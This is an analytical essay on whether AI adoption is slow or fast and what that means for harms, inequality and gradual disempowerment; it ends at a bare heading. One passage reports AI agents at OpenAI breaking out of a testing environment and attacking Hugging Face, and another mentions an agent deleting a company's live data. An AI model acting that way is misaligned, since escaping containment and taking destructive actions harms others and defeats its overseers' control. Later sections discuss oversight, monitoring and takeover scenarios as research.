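Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that success on easily checked tasks is a poor predictor of success in open-ended research. In their test, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading agents produced. This result is compatible with METR's finding, since an assistant that can't write a good paper alone can still help its user work much faster. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

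The thesis can accommodate fast adoption in AI research because researchers can usually discard a failed experiment without much harm, unlike a hospital that has given a patient the wrong drug. But some mistakes at OpenAI have been more serious. Kahn reports that over the summer a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. By October the median researcher there was using about four times as much AI as in mid-August. Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious mistakes to slow adoption, but at OpenAI the effect on researchers' use did not last long.

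### Large firms, small firms and the state

Outside the AI companies, larger businesses are more likely to use AI. Willison averaged the Census Bureau's six most recent surveys as of late October 2026. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Because use is rising, these twelve-week averages slightly understate the current level in each group.

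Most businesses are small, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one that does. According to The Culled Criterion, 18% of firms were using AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment, though not all of their workers necessarily used AI themselves. Yotzov and colleagues also found higher use at younger and more productive firms. If AI makes its users more productive, firms that were already ahead are benefiting first, though nine in ten executives have not yet noticed a productivity gain.

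There is much less evidence on adoption by governments, and the Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products, it gave them 180 days, which suggests that at least some of its systems had come to depend on Claude. DOGE pushed AI into federal agencies within months. But Narayanan and Kapoor note in their September 2025 guide that air traffic control is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious harm of not modernising it.

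These examples show that one part of a government can adopt AI quickly while another hardly adopts it at all. They are too few to establish that security services adopt AI faster than welfare offices or schools. That is plausible, since security services tend to have large budgets and can keep their failures secret, while ordinary public bodies must follow slow procurement rules and answer for their mistakes in public. But the secrecy of security services also makes the claim hard to check.

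Comparisons between countries are also incomplete. The executives' survey covers four rich countries and the Census Bureau's covers one, so neither measures how far behind poorer countries are. In a January 2026 report, OpenAI urged governments to close a growing gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, which it calls a "capability overhang". OpenAI has an interest in selling more AI, but the gap is real, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it exists.

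### Is diffusion slow, and is it even?

On average, diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense still looks slow. The best evidence is that the executives surveyed use AI for only 1.5 hours a week and that nine firms in ten report no effect on jobs or productivity. However, the number of businesses using AI is growing quickly, and the heaviest users are changing too fast for a three-year survey to capture. This evidence doesn't establish that deep adoption will take decades, because the first few years of shallow use would look much the same whether diffusion was slow or fast. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, partly to collect better evidence on the pace.

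Diffusion is uneven, and an average can hide how uneven it is. Suppose that, of 100 firms of equal size, 99 become 1% more productive and one doubles its output. Average productivity rises by about 2%, which an economist might reasonably call a slow start, but the firm that doubled its output now produces almost twice as much as any of its rivals.

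## Whether slow adoption makes these harms milder or worse

Narayanan and Kapoor find slow adoption mostly reassuring because it gives people time to notice problems and respond. But a firm already ahead of its rivals gets the same extra time and may use it to extend its lead.

### The case for milder harm

The argument that slow adoption makes these harms milder starts from the claim that AI does harm when people deploy it. A hiring model, for example, can't reject applicants until an employer uses it. If deployment takes decades, the harm also arrives over decades. The next two steps are that people can notice slow harm while it is still small, and that institutions can use the time to change the rules. These are much weaker than the first two steps, which are fairly strong.

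Some harms begin before deployment, such as the filming of factory workers to train robots, but most of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor list depend on AI being used. They have evidence that deployment is slow for serious decisions in particular. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites about 50 uses of machine learning they compiled, all of which predict what individuals will do and inform decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these systems still rely on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was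 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on a diagnosis it was supposed to make before the doctor did.

This evidence is only partly reassuring, because the slow spread of modern AI doesn't mean that automated decisions about people have spread slowly. Hospitals were already using Epic's tool when it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that predictive systems of this kind have proliferated, and that only the newer methods have been slow to reach them. Old, simple models can discriminate too.

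People can see and correct a slow harm much more easily when they can tell what caused it. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs, including automatic halts to trading. Self-driving cars also support the optimistic view. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo, which had the best safety record.

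Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of social media is evidence against the idea that slow adoption makes harms milder. Its recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills, but regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a car crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, while research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive. Transport regulators have also had a century to develop standards. Speed doesn't explain the difference in regulation, since the Flash Crash led to new rules even though it was over in an hour, and social media mostly hasn't despite spreading over years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Rising inequality and the loss of social trust look much more like the harms of social media.

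Some history supports the final step, that institutions will use the time. Companies in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this ended once regulation made companies bear the costs. But they also call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the reform of rigid institutions as much less certain than gradual changes in users' habits. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that slowing change "can buy valuable time" to shape a technology's effects, but warned that institutions need serious reform. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't really predict that institutions will use the time, but they hope so and recommend ways to make it more likely.

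The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives a further reason to doubt that early warnings would be useful. It accepts that institutions may absorb AI slowly, but points out that slow absorption is evidence about the institutions and reveals little about the technology. A change can start gradually and still end up unlike any earlier one. If that is right, the small harms that people notice in the first decade may be a poor guide to the large ones that follow.

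### Gains for those who go first

Even when average adoption is slow, a few users can get far ahead, and their advantage matters most in contests, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. In his Seoul keynote, Narayanan said AI has made it a lot easier to file lawsuits. He and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that in legal services and scientific research, productivity gains often lead to an arms race that produces little of value for society.

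Slow adoption can make these harms worse when one side of a dispute adopts AI much later than the other. If both sides in a lawsuit have AI, the gains roughly cancel out and both file more paperwork, but while only one side has it, that side has an advantage. Suppose a large landlord uses AI to file eviction cases at a tenth of the old cost, and the local legal aid office takes eight more years to adopt anything comparable. The contest may eventually be as even as it was before, but tenants who lost their homes during those eight years will not get them back.

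Countries can fall behind in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, with major effects on their power and growth. They use Ding's work to argue that governments should remove barriers to useful adoption. His work also implies that a country where AI spreads slowly may lose power to one where it spreads quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says advanced automation would be a disaster for the developing world even in the best case, in which people in an automated economy spend more on services whose value depends on the human who provides them. It describes this view as weakly held and offers little evidence for it.

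Adopting AI early also has drawbacks. Narayanan said that many companies that rushed to automate their processes with AI agents are now discovering the limits and expenses, and sometimes legal liability, as when an agent deletes a company's live data. Later adopters can copy what worked and avoid the failures. The lasting advantage therefore goes to organisations that learn to use AI productively before others do, which may not be the first to buy it.

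### Harm that sets off no alarm

Sudden disasters often lead to new laws. New York rewrote its factory rules after a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory killed 146 people in 1911. A slow decline has no single event to prompt legislators to act, and the people living through it may not notice it.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could happen inside a firm without anyone acting in bad faith. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that they need fewer people and stop hiring juniors. Output holds up and costs fall. Meanwhile, fewer employees learn the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff, and the firm comes to depend more on an outside AI platform. Managers discover the loss when something unfamiliar breaks and nobody left at the firm understands the system. If many firms do this, young people find fewer ways into the profession and the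 platforms gain power over their customers.

The paper synthesizes other research, mostly about software, and has no new data on how common this pattern is. Its most striking evidence is a trial that METR ran in 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own large projects. With AI tools they took 19% longer, yet they believed the tools had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. But if skilled people can misjudge whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, a manager two levels above them could easily miss a gradual loss of skill.

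Better measurement would help, and Narayanan and Kapoor make it central to their policy proposals. They point out a flaw in the AI Incident Database, which collects its cases from news reports and so misses events that never become news. It will probably record a chatbot's absurd legal advice but miss a profession that hires slightly fewer graduates each year. Even good employment statistics wouldn't settle whether AI was the cause, since high interest rates or earlier over-hiring can also reduce the number of junior jobs.

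### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. By the time that view changed, millions of people depended on cars to get to work.

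Slow adoption eases the dilemma only if it gives people more time to learn about a technology's effects before they commit to it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, organisations start using a technology long before they reorganise around it, and the largest effects come with the reorganisation. A contract or a habit can therefore be in place years before anyone sees what it leads to.

For example, a state might sign a 15-year contract for an AI system to process welfare claims, with clerks checking every decision. The system works well enough, so the state stops replacing clerks who retire. In year eight, researchers find that the system wrongly rejects many disabled claimants. The state could have changed course easily in the first year, but its contract now has seven years left and hardly anyone remembers how to process a claim by hand. If the state had made the whole change in two years,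 the problem might have appeared while the old staff were still available.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the first half of the dilemma seriously, agreeing with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that rules based on predicted risks suit AI poorly because risks are hard to identify before deployment. They also warn that early rules can lock in categories that later make no sense. For example, a law that labels all insurance software "high-risk" would treat a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that decides whether to pay a claim. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the thesis implies that new AI safety laws would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets.

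The review reads too much into Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted electricity. They were talking about the world after advanced AI. For the nearer future, they want developers to report harmful incidents, and they favour "anticipatory AI ethics", which means identifying ethical problems early and using the results to shape how people deploy a technology. As an example of a useful early rule, they cite the clear requirements that the Federal Aviation Administration set for small drones in 2016, while the industry was still young. Registrations and uses then grew rapidly. But a regulator can set requirements for a drone and its pilot without predicting much about society. It is harder to write an early rule against a loss of trust in the press, or against a welfare office's gradual dependence on one supplier.

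### Engels' pause

A transition can end well even if many of the people who live through it get no share of the gains. Allen (2009) analyses the best-known case in *Engels' pause*, named after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

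If wages had kept pace with output from 1780, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830, the worst stretch. A child who started work in a cotton mill at 10 in 1800 was 50 when wages began to rise in line with output. Later workers made up most of the lost ground, but those who had already died did not benefit.

Allen explains the pause through investment. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%. Owners invested part of their profits in more machines and buildings. Wages started to keep up with productivity only once there was enough capital for the new technology. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the tariffs that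 kept food expensive, but Allen thinks the economic model accounts for the pattern well enough without them. On this view, rising inequality was part of how the Industrial Revolution worked, because profits paid for its expansion.

Economic historians still dispute this account. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than the standard figures suggest, which would mean that workers gained the most. Allen finds Clark's estimates unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer data and agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay. But labour's share of national income changed little.

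Both can be true because a weaver compares wages with the cost of bread and rent, while a mill owner compares them with the price of cloth. If bread gets more expensive relative to cloth, the weaver's standard of living can lag even though the owner pays out the same share of revenue in wages as before. Crafts argues that modest productivity growth held back both wages and output per worker, and concludes that this episode is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share.

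If Crafts is right that slow progress was itself the problem, a slow AI transition would disappoint workers mainly because there would be little extra income to share. If Allen is right, the danger is that technology advances faster than the investment needed to spread its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of rapid progress in the laboratory and decades of adaptation outside it looks rather like Allen's account. The comparison isn't exact, because investors are putting so much money into data centres that capital may be less scarce today than the ability to reorganise work.

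Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should compensate people who stand to lose from automation. A slow transition makes part of this task easier. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, an occupation that stops hiring will lose half its workers to retirement in 20 years, with no dismissals. But then the people who lose out are young people who never got in, and a government would struggle to compensate them for jobs that were never advertised. Compensating people for stagnant wages is harder still, because millions of them lose a little each year and none can say exactly when the loss occurred. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to follow industrialisation in displacing people before it brings widespread benefits, and thinks bargaining power and market concentration will affect the outcome more than the technology will.

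### Slow for everyone or slow for some

"Slow adoption" can mean that everyone adopts AI slowly and at a similar pace, or that a few organisations adopt it quickly and the rest much later. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters.

In a hypothetical industry, leaders and followers start out equal. Once the leaders use AI productively, they gain an advantage worth 20% of a year's output every year until the followers catch up. When the accumulated gains reach two years' worth of output, the leaders become entrenched. They can then buy their rivals, survive any price war and pay for enough lobbying that ordinary competition and politics no longer undo their position.

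If every firm takes 20 years to adopt AI but they all adopt it at the same pace, none gains an advantage. If the followers are five years behind, the leaders gain one year's worth of output (5 × 20%), which is half the threshold. If the followers are 20 years behind, the leaders reach the threshold in year 10, and a government that needs 12 years to notice the problem, pass a law and enforce it is two years too late.

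If the yearly gain were halved to 10% and the lag were still 20 years, the leaders would not reach the threshold until year 20. The government would act in time, in year 12, when they had accumulated only 1.2 years' worth.

In general, if *g* is the yearly gain and *T* is the threshold, the leaders need *T/g* years to become entrenched. They succeed if that time is shorter than both the followers' lag and the government's response time. In the first version *T/g* is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 years, and in the second it is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 years.

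Slow adoption therefore helps when it holds back the leaders, since it lowers *g*, but hurts when it holds back only the followers, since the leaders then have longer to accumulate gains. The barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe affect both groups, but a company with good data, skilled engineers and plenty of money can get past them sooner than a small manufacturer or a town council. Organisations differ widely in how heavily they use AI, which is a reason to worry about the lag, though nobody has measured how much the heaviest users gain from AI each year or how much they would have to gain to become entrenched.

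The example is also too simple, because gains rarely accumulate in a straight line. If the leaders reinvest, so that each year's gain is 10% larger than the last, they will pass the original threshold during year eight. But followers who copy the leaders and learn from their mistakes can shorten the lag without government help. The assumed 12-year response time might also be optimistic, since Congress took 19 years after its first law on railway rates to establish clear power over maximum rates.

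### Attackers, propagandists and officials

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption. The concession concerns misuse, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the reasons for it apply more widely.

Slow adoption can make harms worse when it delays defenders much more than attackers. A hospital needs software that works nearly every time, and it has to connect that software to old records, train its staff, satisfy regulators and answer to patients when something goes wrong. A criminal who sends a million AI-written emails and fools one recipient in 10,000 has 100 victims, and the failed emails cost almost nothing. With no regulator to satisfy or staff to retrain, the criminal can start using AI while the hospital is still going through its usual slow process to adopt better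 defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan recall that attackers also had the advantage in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually caught up, and AI can help them do so again. Google, for instance, has used language models to improve the automated tools that look for flaws in open-source software. But Google is one of the best-equipped defenders in the world, and a rural hospital may be many years behind it.

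#### Propaganda

A propagandist is in much the same position as a criminal who sends phishing emails. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to build a model that refuses to help with phishing. Finding a company's employees online and writing them a persuasive message are both innocent tasks, and the model can't distinguish a marketing message from a phishing one. It also can't distinguish an honest political campaign from a dishonest one. One person can produce thousands of messages, and only a few need to succeed. The concession therefore covers producing propaganda.

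AI-generated propaganda only has an effect if people see it, which usually depends on a platform or a broadcaster, and then believe it. The AI manipulation of elections that people feared had not happened by September 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

That prediction leaves out much of politics, however, because believing a false story about a candidate has almost no consequences for the believer. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise some tests of AI persuasion for only asking people whether they believe a claim, which reveals little about whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The criticism is fair if the worry is about dangerous acts, but a propagandist often needs people only to believe a claim that has little consequence for them personally.

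#### Surveillance

Surveillance agencies are large organisations that have to buy systems, connect databases and train analysts, so they can't skip adoption as a lone criminal can. But they suffer little of the harm from their own mistakes, which is one of the strongest brakes on adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also say that industries have neglected safety when companies could make the harm fall on someone else. If an agency flags an innocent person, that person suffers nearly all the harm, and secrecy may prevent them from ever learning why they lost a job or missed a flight.

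An agency might therefore accept a system that no bank would use on its own customers. This argument rests on incentives, and there is too little public evidence to say whether agencies do adopt AI faster. Courts and oversight committees can impose some of the consequences that agencies otherwise avoid where they are independent of them, but they are weakest in the countries where surveillance does the most harm.

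#### Seizing power

The concession applies least to officials who want to seize power. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". A president who refuses to leave office needs the cooperation of soldiers, judges and clerks. To replace them, AI would have to run courts, payrolls and police forces reliably, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption that deep to take decades. Slow adoption therefore offers protection here, because people who can refuse an order will stay in their posts for longer.

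Slow adoption offers incomplete protection because an official trying to take power can also use AI for narrower jobs that don't require redesigning government, such as searching employees' messages for signs of disloyalty. A purge can go ahead even if the software picks many of the wrong people, and an official can disable an agency without having software that can do the agency's work.

In general, slow adoption restrains people who need AI to work reliably and who are harmed themselves when it fails. It restrains people much less if they need AI to succeed only occasionally, or if their failures hurt somebody else. Most businesses belong to the first group, which may be why the thesis is more convincing about jobs than about political power.

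### What faster adoption would cost

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that all these complaints compare slow adoption with an ideal, when the real alternative is fast adoption, which would also harm some people and leave less time to help them. An occupation can shrink by half over 20 years mostly through retirement, but if it shrinks that much in two years, almost all the lost workers have to be dismissed. If every hospital had installed Epic's sepsis tool in the same month, many more patients would have been exposed to its errors before doctors found them. Makrehchi suggests, as a rough test, that AI still resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and laws can adapt to it within years, but not if it overwhelms them within months.

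Uneven adoption also helps researchers find out what AI does. When some schools use an AI tutor and similar schools don't, researchers can compare their pupils. If every school adopts the tutor at once, researchers lose that comparison and can't easily tell whether the tutor caused a fall in test scores. Slow adoption could therefore make it easier to identify the cause of a harm, which regulators have struggled to do with social media. But the same lag lets leaders pull ahead, so this advantage is worth having only if someone does the research and acts on it while the lag is still short.

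This is a good reply to anyone who wants to speed AI up everywhere. It doesn't show that slowness is good in itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it is. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat the status quo as a goal, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. Delaying safer cars means some people die in crashes that could have been avoided, and banning AI legal advice leaves people who can't afford a lawyer without advice while their opponents' lawyers use AI freely.

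In the invented industry, faster adoption helps if the followers are the ones speeding up. If the leaders double their yearly gain to 40% and the followers stay 20 years behind, entrenchment begins in year five instead of year 10. If the leaders keep their original pace and the followers catch up within five years, it never begins. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend public spending on AI literacy, training and open government data, partly because private companies are likely to invest too little in things that benefit everyone. Such spending should help followers more than leaders, who can already pay for their own training and data. It would do little for people under surveillance, who cannot catch up with an agency that has the legal power to search their records.

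## Whether slow harm can become permanent

Some slow harms of earlier technologies ended, though late. British wages caught up with output, and Congress took control of railway rates. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI's systemic harms extremely serious but say, without argument, that they are "unlikely to be existential".

In this debate, "existential" covers only human extinction and any irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. A country could lose its democracy for good without the loss being existential, as long as people elsewhere kept theirs. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the limit even if some of the harm proved permanent.

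### Many small harms and one trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI harms build up over years and make one another worse. This weakens society until an event it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

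Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into people's homes through internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors, and governments of every kind practise mass surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots break out. People who have stopped trusting the news and their governments can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

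Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kasirzadeh still relies heavily on threat actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about the course capitalism is already taking. Their criticism is fairer to her 2040 scenario than to the underlying idea, because her definition requires only some triggering event. A solar storm or a banking crisis could presumably bring down a weakened society just as a hacker could. A bigger difference, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't mention, is speed. The job losses in her scenario come from a rollout too rapid for workers to retrain, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor predict a slow one.

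"AI as Normal Technology" has better grounds for doubting that the harm would be existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic is also a poor example of permanent harm, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. For slow harm to become permanent, something has to stop people from repairing the damage.

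### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow harm that could become permanent without an attacker or a collapse. The paper defines gradual disempowerment as the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in all three.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

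People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms do well by making those things. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of income at around 60% for over a century, although Krugman says it was already falling before the AI boom. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce for them.

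Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to find people willing to staff the police. AI could weaken these needs by generating most government revenue and doing much of the work of police officers.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can create and spread ideas without people, which removes this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona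 after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect workers, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also create new problems. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would rely on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

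People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose wages start at 60% of national income and grow by 2% a year, while the economy grows by 5%. After 50 years wages are 2.7 times as high, but they make up only 14% of national income. Workers earn more every year, so there is no obvious moment to object. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and consider it an enormous loss of human potential. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

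#### What the argument requires of AI

None of this requires a superintelligence or a sudden leap in capability. But some steps do require AI to replace most human work.

| Step in the argument | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Nothing, since this is a claim about history |
| Firms and governments adopt AI to keep up with rivals | Some tasks better or more cheaply than people |
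| Employers and tax authorities stop depending on workers | Most human work, including new kinds of work |
| Power in one area buys power in another | Nothing new, since lobbying already works this way |
| People can't win their influence back | Most human work, including that of police, soldiers and officials |

Whether slow harm can become permanent therefore depends on labour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats labour as decisive. In its model of gradual loss of control, widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

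The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, which is roughly what many researchers mean by AGI. They are right that AI can reach that level by increments, but stressing this makes the requirement sound smaller than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the argument's claims about history, competition and lobbying, most of which resemble their own, and still deny that AI will make workers unnecessary.

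### People whose job is to control AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing percentage of jobs will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. Before the Industrial Revolution, most work was manual. Factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect office work to change in a similar way. They quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who, besides driving, inspect their vehicles twice a day, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs and handle paperwork. Software that can drive on a highway doesn't do most of these other tasks.

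If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, employers will keep needing workers and governments will keep taxing wages, so the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe will never start.

The labour market has so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Thompson noted that US unemployment was still under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". This is good evidence about AI in early 2026, but Kulveit and colleagues describe what would happen if AI could do those jobs, so it doesn't count against their argument.

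*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting AI to develop gradually into something very like AGI over the next few decades. On that reading, he and the disempowerment theorists disagree mainly about when such AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject that reading, because they think valuable work will keep moving to whatever machines can't do. But they also accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they don't explain why there would always be enough such work for people.

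#### How many controllers?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI labour, because its speed, scale and complexity would be too great. They also expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that when a person has to approve every action, usually either the person starts approving without checking or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They call automating whole tasks an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the resulting safety risks to hold firms back.

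Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. These methods are practical because a few people can supervise a very large number of actions, but that is a problem for the reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a larger percentage of jobs will involve control, which is compatible with almost any total number of jobs. For example, a firm might have 1,000 employees, 50 of whom supervise AI. If ten years later it has 100 employees and 80 of them supervise AI, control work has risen from 5% of jobs to 80%, even though the firm employs 900 fewer people.

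Other firms might hire those 900. If they didn't, and the same thing happened across a whole country, people would still control AI, but most people would have no part in it. Suppose a country has 100 million working-age adults and 2 million of them run its AI systems. Those 2 million can stop the economy by walking out, which gives them enormous leverage. The other 98 million can still vote and protest, but they have no labour to withhold. A government that wants to stay in power therefore has to keep the 2 million happy, and it can afford to. Paying each of them an extra $50,000 a year costs $100 billion, while paying all 100 million adults the same amount would cost $5 trillion.

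Kulveit and colleagues mostly fear a world in which AI systems, rather than a small group of people, end up with the power. Rule by 2 million people would probably be less durable than rule by AI systems, since the people could quarrel, leak secrets or refuse orders. But they would also have good reason to protect their position, for instance by controlling who can train for the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that humans will remain in control could be correct in such a country, but it would reassure only the people who held that control.

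### From amplified trends to lost democracy

*Extinction-level capitalism* (June 2026), by Matthew Butterick, starts from nearly the same premise as Narayanan and Kapoor but is much more pessimistic. Butterick, a lawyer, designer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, writes that AI "only needs to amplify existing trends", above all the concentration of capital, to do political damage, even without an attacker or malfunction. He concludes that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy, possibly irreversibly.

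The political theorist Langdon Winner gives a small-scale example, the mechanical tomato harvester. It worked exactly as its designers intended and was very productive, but it was so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could buy one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 by 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

Butterick expects AI to do something similar to office workers, after half a century in which American productivity rose by 74.4% and wages by only 9.2%. People without wages would come to rely on AI companies for cheap or free "goodies", perhaps including food and health care. The First Amendment prevents the government from denying someone an unemployment check for insulting it, but a private company could cut off its critics. If the government then tried to regulate the company, many citizens might side with the company because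 they depend on it.

The amplifier premise isn't enough to support Butterick's conclusion that liberal democracy will end. If AI amplifies wage stagnation, workers will have disappointing pay, but they will still have jobs and employers will still need them. Butterick also needs the premises that AI will replace labour on a large scale and that the people it replaces will depend on private companies for what they need. The support for large-scale replacement is mostly AI executives' predictions and investors' spending, and both groups could be wrong. To support the premise about dependence, Butterick argues that it is inconceivable that AI companies would consent to high taxes. But a government needs a company's consent to tax it only if the company is already more powerful than the government, which is what Butterick is trying to prove.

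More usefully, Butterick compares an AI economy to countries that live on oil, where governments can buy support without taxing their citizens much. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, took control of the national oil company, spent its revenue on popular social programmes, and used that popularity to abolish term limits and capture the courts. The state handed out these benefits, so public provision isn't automatically safer than the private provision that worries Butterick. Norway discovered oil in the 1960s and later put its surplus revenue into a fund that now holds over $2 trillion. It remains a robust democracy, though Butterick thinks the money has made its government less disciplined. Income that doesn't depend on citizens' work seems to make democracy easier to lose, but it doesn't make the loss inevitable.

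Butterick concedes at the end that AI companies still need people more than people need them, and that people have more leverage while that lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, but would expect it to last much longer than Butterick does. They could accept Butterick's whole argument without giving up their limit, because the end of American democracy would not by itself be an existential catastrophe.

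### Would people let it happen?

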